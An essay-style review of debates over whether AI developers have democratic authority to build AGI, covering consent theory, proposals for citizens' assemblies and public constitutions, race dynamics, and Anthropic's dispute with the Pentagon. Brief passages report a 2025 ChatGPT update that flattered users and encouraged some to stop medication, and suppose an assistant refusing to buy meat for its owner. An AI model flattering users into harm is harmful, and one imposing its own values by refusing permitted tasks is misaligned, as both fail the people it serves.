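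A careful developer would make the narrower claim that if it stopped, a less scrupulous rival would build AGI anyway. This is a serious argument about what one company should do, since stopping alone might achieve little if the claim is true. But every leading developer can say the same about the others, and it is true because they all keep building. That also gives them a reason to seek a joint limit, and some now do. In 2026 Clark published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included co-founders and chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said, "We need to slow down." People who call for a slowdown presumably think one is possible. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical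 of the industry, argues that the prevailing story about AI has itself produced the sense of inevitability.

The appeal to past inventors is weaker. Nobody voted on the printing press or electricity, but as Samuel notes, there was hardly any way to consult a whole society before mass communication, and a printing press could not wipe out humanity. More importantly, inventors today often do need permission. A company cannot sell a new medicine or open a nuclear power station until a regulator acting under public law approves it. Anyone who thinks AGI is at least as dangerous as a new medicine has to explain why it should need less permission.

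### The cost of waiting for permission

If "their authorization" in the first premise means the agreement of every person affected, one objector could stop almost anything, including a vaccine programme or a railway. Read literally, the premise would also rule out much of ordinary life, since a new shop can ruin an old one without its owner's agreement. The argument needs to cover only changes that are grave, hard to reverse and impossible to avoid, and it needs to accept some collective decision in place of unanimity. Locke's majority rule is not enough, because nobody has joined a community that includes everyone AGI would affect. A majority of Americans, for example, has no obvious authority to accept the risk for people in Kenya.

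Waiting to build AGI can also harm people who never agreed to wait. In an op-ed that Platformer discusses, Altman cites new power to heal people as one reason to accept the disruption AI will cause. If AGI would cure a disease ten years sooner, some people will die because of the delay, and they may have had no say in it either. Waiting is easier to reverse than building, since society can build AGI later but cannot unbuild it. However, building it later would not help the patients who die in the meantime.

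People disagree about which danger is worse, and they will all have to live with the same outcome. Collective decisions are meant for disagreements like this. The harm from waiting is therefore a good reason to decide soon, but it does not entitle one side to decide for everyone else.

### Selling a product and exercising power

Developers can also say that they sell products and do not govern anyone. This is a good reply to a strict appeal to consent of the governed. But the first premise is about imposing a change on people, which a company can do without governing them. Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. The company governs nobody, but its neighbours would still be entitled to object. Even Locke's freedom to act "without asking leave" would not protect the company, because that freedom does not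 extend to harming others.

However, a developer could answer an argument that relies only on danger by making AGI safe, without asking anyone's permission. Lazar and Pascal's worry about power would remain, because people might hand their decisions to a perfectly safe AGI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) finds a similar problem in present-day systems, where companies make choices that resemble public rules, such as who must prove their identity before using dangerous capabilities and whether operators can see what users do.

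When the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI at all if it is like a nuclear weapon, Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at the same time. He said the main question is how society governs such factories. The comparison explains why a total ban would sacrifice so many benefits. But it also gives considerable support to the charge, since few people would let a company open such a factory before discussing the rules.

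### Amodei's answer and Lovely's rejoinder

Amodei has not claimed a mandate. On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025). In the same interview, he told CBS News he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation. In a 2026 essay, he announced that Anthropic was proposing legislation on testing the most capable models and would back it with substantial funds.

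An AI developer may not need a mandate of its own if elected governments set limits on what it can do. Nobody elects the head of an airline, and passengers accept this because the law limits what airlines may do.

In November 2026 Axios reported that other AI executives were objecting to the idea that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI, a view Axios called common inside Anthropic. Amodei denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said he had constantly argued that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes".

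Lovely replied that any legitimate process for such a transformative technology would begin by deciding whether to build it, and that Amodei had already made that decision for everyone else. He asked whether any country's public would choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour, or would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He also noted that Amodei had told an interviewer in February that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. Since Amodei thinks very powerful AI could arrive within about a year, Lovely suspects that democratic input would come too late.

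Lovely is too sure how people would vote. They will answer differently when asked about a machine that replaces workers than when asked about one that cures cancer, and AGI might do both. Amodei's answer to CBS in September was also less definite than Lovely's claim that he would apparently never accept a fully subordinate position to any government or group of governments. Amodei was unsure about handing the technology over, but open to some kind of joint oversight by elected governments.

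But Lovely has the stronger argument about the order of events. Regulation can legitimately govern a company that nobody elected, but once AGI exists, legislators can no longer decide whether to build it. Amodei's answer would be much stronger if Anthropic committed in advance to accept a democratic decision against building AGI, at least if its rivals had to accept it too.

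## Proposals for public authorization (2022 to 2026)

A developer can promise to accept a democratic decision about AGI only if somebody is entitled to make that decision. Since 2022, several writers have proposed new bodies to make such decisions, or new uses for existing bodies. Others doubt that the public should have a larger role in AI.

### The dispute over democratizing AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposed calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argued that wider participation meets no real demand for legitimacy and duplicates existing governance. He also argued that it uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that concern its supporters. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more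 democratic.

The charge of duplication is convincing where a regulator already oversees the use of AI. For example, discrimination law covers a bank's lending algorithm, so a separate public panel might add little. The charge is much less convincing for AGI, because no agency decides whether anyone may build it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight common arguments that they think rest on misconceptions. Himmelreich himself says the question is less whether to democratize AI than how, so the two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest.

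*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting experts in ethics choose a model's values, an approach it calls epistocratic, with letting the people the model affects choose them. A developer could justify its choice with a proof that the values were right, but nobody has such a proof and reasonable people disagree. Supporters of democracy therefore hope that a fair procedure can justify the choice instead.

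Some proponents expect the public to give better answers, and they appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority voting. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each person's chance is 40 percent, that falls to about 2 percent. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters influence one another, that a panel of experts could use the same theorem, and that the theorem assumes there is a right answer, which people are unsure about.

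The other argument for democracy is that a model's rules can coerce people. Steingrüber and Baum say its supporters must show that such coercion is possible, that it would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that experts could neither prevent nor justify it. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its owner. He has probably been coerced if that assistant has become the only practical way to shop, but not if he can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Experts could therefore avoid much of the problem by ensuring that people can choose between models with different values.

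That may be a good answer for users, but not for people who object to AGI itself.

Steingrüber and Baum also ask what justifies the democratic procedure, because some of the people affected may reject equal votes or majority rule. Locke answered that everyone had first agreed to join political society, but that answer is not available for AI. They conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two with safeguards against monopoly.

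Even if a model has excellent values, people can still dispute who had the right to choose them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media gave people far more opportunities to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules. Meta responded by creating the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions. Abiri thinks procedures like these can make a company's decisions fairer without justifying the company's power to make them.

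Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, to mean people's belief that power is rightful. Some of his evidence shows that this belief can be far from consent. He cites research in which orderly legal rules, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made Chinese respondents see even online censorship as more legitimate. A developer might similarly win acceptance by publishing orderly rules and following them. Abiri thinks such acceptance is fragile, especially in democracies, and wants the public to write the rules as well.

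### Why a sample is not a mandate

The easiest way to involve the public is to ask some of them. For a random sample of *n* people and a question that divides opinion evenly, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)**

A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. If 60 percent of them want a rule, probably between 57 and 63 percent of the whole public does too. The size of the country hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent the opinions of 300 million about as well as those of 3 million.

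But nobody has empowered those 1,000 people to decide anything, and the rest of the public has not agreed to follow their answers. A jury of twelve would be useless as an opinion poll, with a margin of error of about 28 points. It can still convict a defendant because the law gives it that power, defines the question it must answer and usually allows an appeal.

Surveying more people gives a developer a better estimate of public opinion but no more authority. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. About eighty times as many people took part as had helped write Anthropic's public constitution, but the company was just as free to ignore them. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on public participation in AI, holds that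 exercises organised by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

A sample of the public can gain authority from a body that already has it. For instance, a parliament could refer a question to a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Landemore notes that assemblies need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, and that only public authorities can provide these.

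### Who would decide, and what would bind developers

The main proposals differ in how much power they would take from developers:

| Proposal | Who decides | What they decide | What makes it binding | How people could revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitutional AI | Legislatures or regulators, after public deliberation | The principles a model must follow | A statute, an agency rule or a supervised industry code | Regular amendments and petitions for change |
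| Constitutions in federal contracts | A council | The principles for models that the government buys | The terms of the contract | Change the terms or end the contract |
| Law as the source of a model's values | Legislatures and courts | A minimum standard of conduct | The model's design, backed by sanctions if the law provides them | Change the law |
| Public reporting after release | People affected by a model | Which faults they report | Nothing, unless whoever runs the system has power over the developer | Keep reporting while the model is in use |
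| Global citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot from around the world | What AI is for and how fast it should advance | Reputation, and the loss of cooperation for those who refuse | Later stages can amend or replace earlier drafts |

Public constitutional AI would train models on written principles, as Anthropic does, but the public would write them. Abiri suggests that representative panels should hear opposing arguments, and that officials should have to adopt the panels' proposals or explain why not. In the strongest version, developers would have to train every frontier model operating in a country on the resulting principles. This version comes closest to authorizing a model's rules, because developers could not ignore them. But it would still leave open whether developers may build AGI.

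The contract proposal is easier to carry out, since a government can choose what it buys without regulating the whole industry. But a developer could avoid the council's constitution by not selling to the government. The council would also have only as much authority as the officials who appointed it.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that more of a model's values should come from law, partly because legitimate institutions made the law. For example, a model selling a product would avoid fraudulent claims whether or not fraud law applied to AI systems. This has an advantage over a new consultation, because legislatures and courts have spent a long time working out how to balance competing interests, and voters can replace the legislators.

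Kolt and colleagues call the law a lower bound and say that their approach is no substitute for regulating developers. It is also unclear whose law a model should follow, because it may operate in one country while its servers, developer, users and the people it affects are in others. The appeal to legitimacy works only if the law itself has a legitimate source, so a model gains no consent by obeying a dictatorship's censorship laws. Legislators also wrote most existing law without AGI in mind, so a developer could build AGI while its models obeyed every rule.

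Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, focus on AI systems after their release. They cite Locke and argue that consent of the governed must last as long as an authority holds power, so people need a way to withdraw it. Under their proposal, anyone affected by a system could report a problem. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on any that were serious enough. American health agencies already monitor vaccines in a similar way.

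Their main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think the complaints spread partly because the fault affected many kinds of user and was often funny. Complaints about a failure that harms only a few people may never spread so widely, so they want a proper reporting system.

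Such reporting would be useful, but calling it a way to revoke consent overstates it, because people who complain can only ask somebody else to act. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer running the reporting system could ignore the results, while an outside organisation could not change the model and would have to rely on legal pressure or the press. Reporting would be closer to revocation if a regulator had to suspend a model once reports reached an agreed level, though this would work only for systems that a company can still withdraw.

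### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

All these proposals except the last could operate within one country. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, want a body that represents the whole world. In a 2023 Fortune article, they and Andrew Sorota made an early case for choosing its members at random.

In August 2026 Landemore described three stages that could lead to a global citizens' assembly on AI. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, and would produce a draft constitution within months. People would then debate the draft online with the help of AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead up to the global assembly, which the United Nations might convene. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares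 it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades because governments and campaigners cited it.

She admits that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but notes that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions left women out, and that later generations corrected this without voiding the constitutions. That is a fair defence of starting imperfectly, but those constitutions governed women for a long time without their consent, and later generations could correct them only because they were still able to change them. Their history would be a poor precedent for a decision to build AGI, which people may not be able to reverse.

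The first stage would also give AI companies a good deal of control. Landemore reports that *The Economist* compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. A model that summarises what the world wants could therefore misrepresent it. She would use several models and have people correct their work in the later stages.

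In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed. In an essay that month, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that agreement between chief executives is not enough, because each company fears its rivals, and the United States and China fear each other. They compare the situation to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take the hare.

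As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country gets a payoff of 4 if both countries slow down, 3 if it races while the other slows down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. Let *p* be the chance that the other country slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better if *p* is above two thirds. Nobody has to force either country to slow down if each is confident enough that the other will.

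If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and confidence in the other would no longer help. This would be a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is one, because a temporary lead might ruin the leader along with everyone else. But the outcome depends on how governments see the race. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown, and quotes the president as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes that will want to race even if he trusts his rival.

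If Landemore and Tang are right about the payoffs, each side needs a way to check on the other and a witness everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own limits would reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of developers and national governments.

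It would be hard to accuse randomly chosen citizens from many countries of working for a competitor. But they could not inspect a data centre without expert help and a government's permission, and the Chinese government might not let its citizens take part freely. Even if people trusted what these citizens reported, that would not automatically give them the right to make decisions. A fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but most people have never agreed to let its winners decide for them, so governments or voters would still have to give the assembly power.

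Abiri doubts that people in different countries would recognise a single global settlement, and suggests national or city forums with local additions. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with aims similar to Landemore's, wants to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. That may be easier to achieve than a new world body, though its influence would depend on the governments involved.

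### Whether elected governments can authorize AGI

Elected governments already have much of the standing that a new assembly would need. Courts enforce their laws, and voters can remove them.

Amodei is right that legislatures are slow, but this favours developers only because they are allowed to continue while legislators deliberate. If the law required approval before anyone trained a model above a certain level of capability, a delay would hold up the developer instead. That could postpone benefits, as approval delays do with medicines. A legislature can reduce the delay by setting limits in advance and leaving an agency to apply them.

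Amodei is more open to joint oversight by democratic governments. Such oversight would give voters in several countries some influence over companies that are mostly American. It would still exclude people who cannot vote out their governments, and a voter in a small country might have very little say.

Critics of AI developers also have to consider that an elected government may want faster AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang, and the administration has refused. That refusal is weak evidence of authorization, because a president's remarks to reporters impose no conditions on developers and Congress has not voted to permit AGI. If Congress did permit it within clear limits, anyone who accepts representative government would have to take that seriously as a decision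 for Americans.

A July 2026 article in Jacobin rejects this route, arguing that elected officials should not govern AI either and that nationalizing it under the current administration would deepen its worst harms. It proposes starting with the question of whom AI affects and how deeply. The principle is attractive, but somebody has to decide who is affected before those people can vote, and with AGI that may be everyone.

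Promises without legal force do not solve the problem. The White House commitment on AI of 29 September 2026 was "morally binding", so the public cannot enforce it if a company or an official later changes course.

Voters could respond in the midterm elections that November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news outlet Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly. It is hard to call the result a mandate for or against building AGI, because voters were also weighing candidates' positions on many other subjects and hardly any of them could vote directly on the question.

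Congress can legislate without a specific mandate, because an election gives representatives authority to act on matters that barely came up in the campaign, and voters can judge them for it later. The new Congress could therefore require permission to build AGI, but Transformer noted that strong AI legislation would still need President Trump's signature.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

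In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In this case the company wanted the restraints, whereas the usual argument about democratic control assumes that the government will want to restrain a company.

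The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

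Consent theory gives the government a strong claim over military policy. Americans elect the president and Congress, who control the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. A supplier that could veto military operations would have public power without public consent. Anthropic's limits seem humane, but Simmons's point that doing good does not give a business a right to rule applies here too. Another developer might use the same power to impose limits that most people would hate.

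Anthropic can answer that it was setting terms for its own product, not ruling anyone, and that the Pentagon could look for another supplier. Even if a private company may not decide how the army fights, that does not mean the company has to help. The government could reasonably refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but penalising the company for those terms is harder to justify. The government's best reply is that a developer that can influence a model after selling it may keep some control over the buyer, and an army has good reason to worry about that.

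An election also does not authorize everything a government later does. Locke thought that legislators hold power on trust, for limited ends, and Americans did not agree to mass surveillance by voting for a president. An official who treats an election as consent to any use of AI makes much the same mistake as a developer who treats a chatbot subscription as consent to AGI.

Congress could settle the matter better than either side by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and voters could demand changes to them.

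People abroad would still have no vote, since they elected neither the American government nor Anthropic. The surveillance limit Anthropic asked for covered only Americans. The limit on autonomous weapons would have mattered more to foreigners, since American weapons are most likely to be aimed at them.
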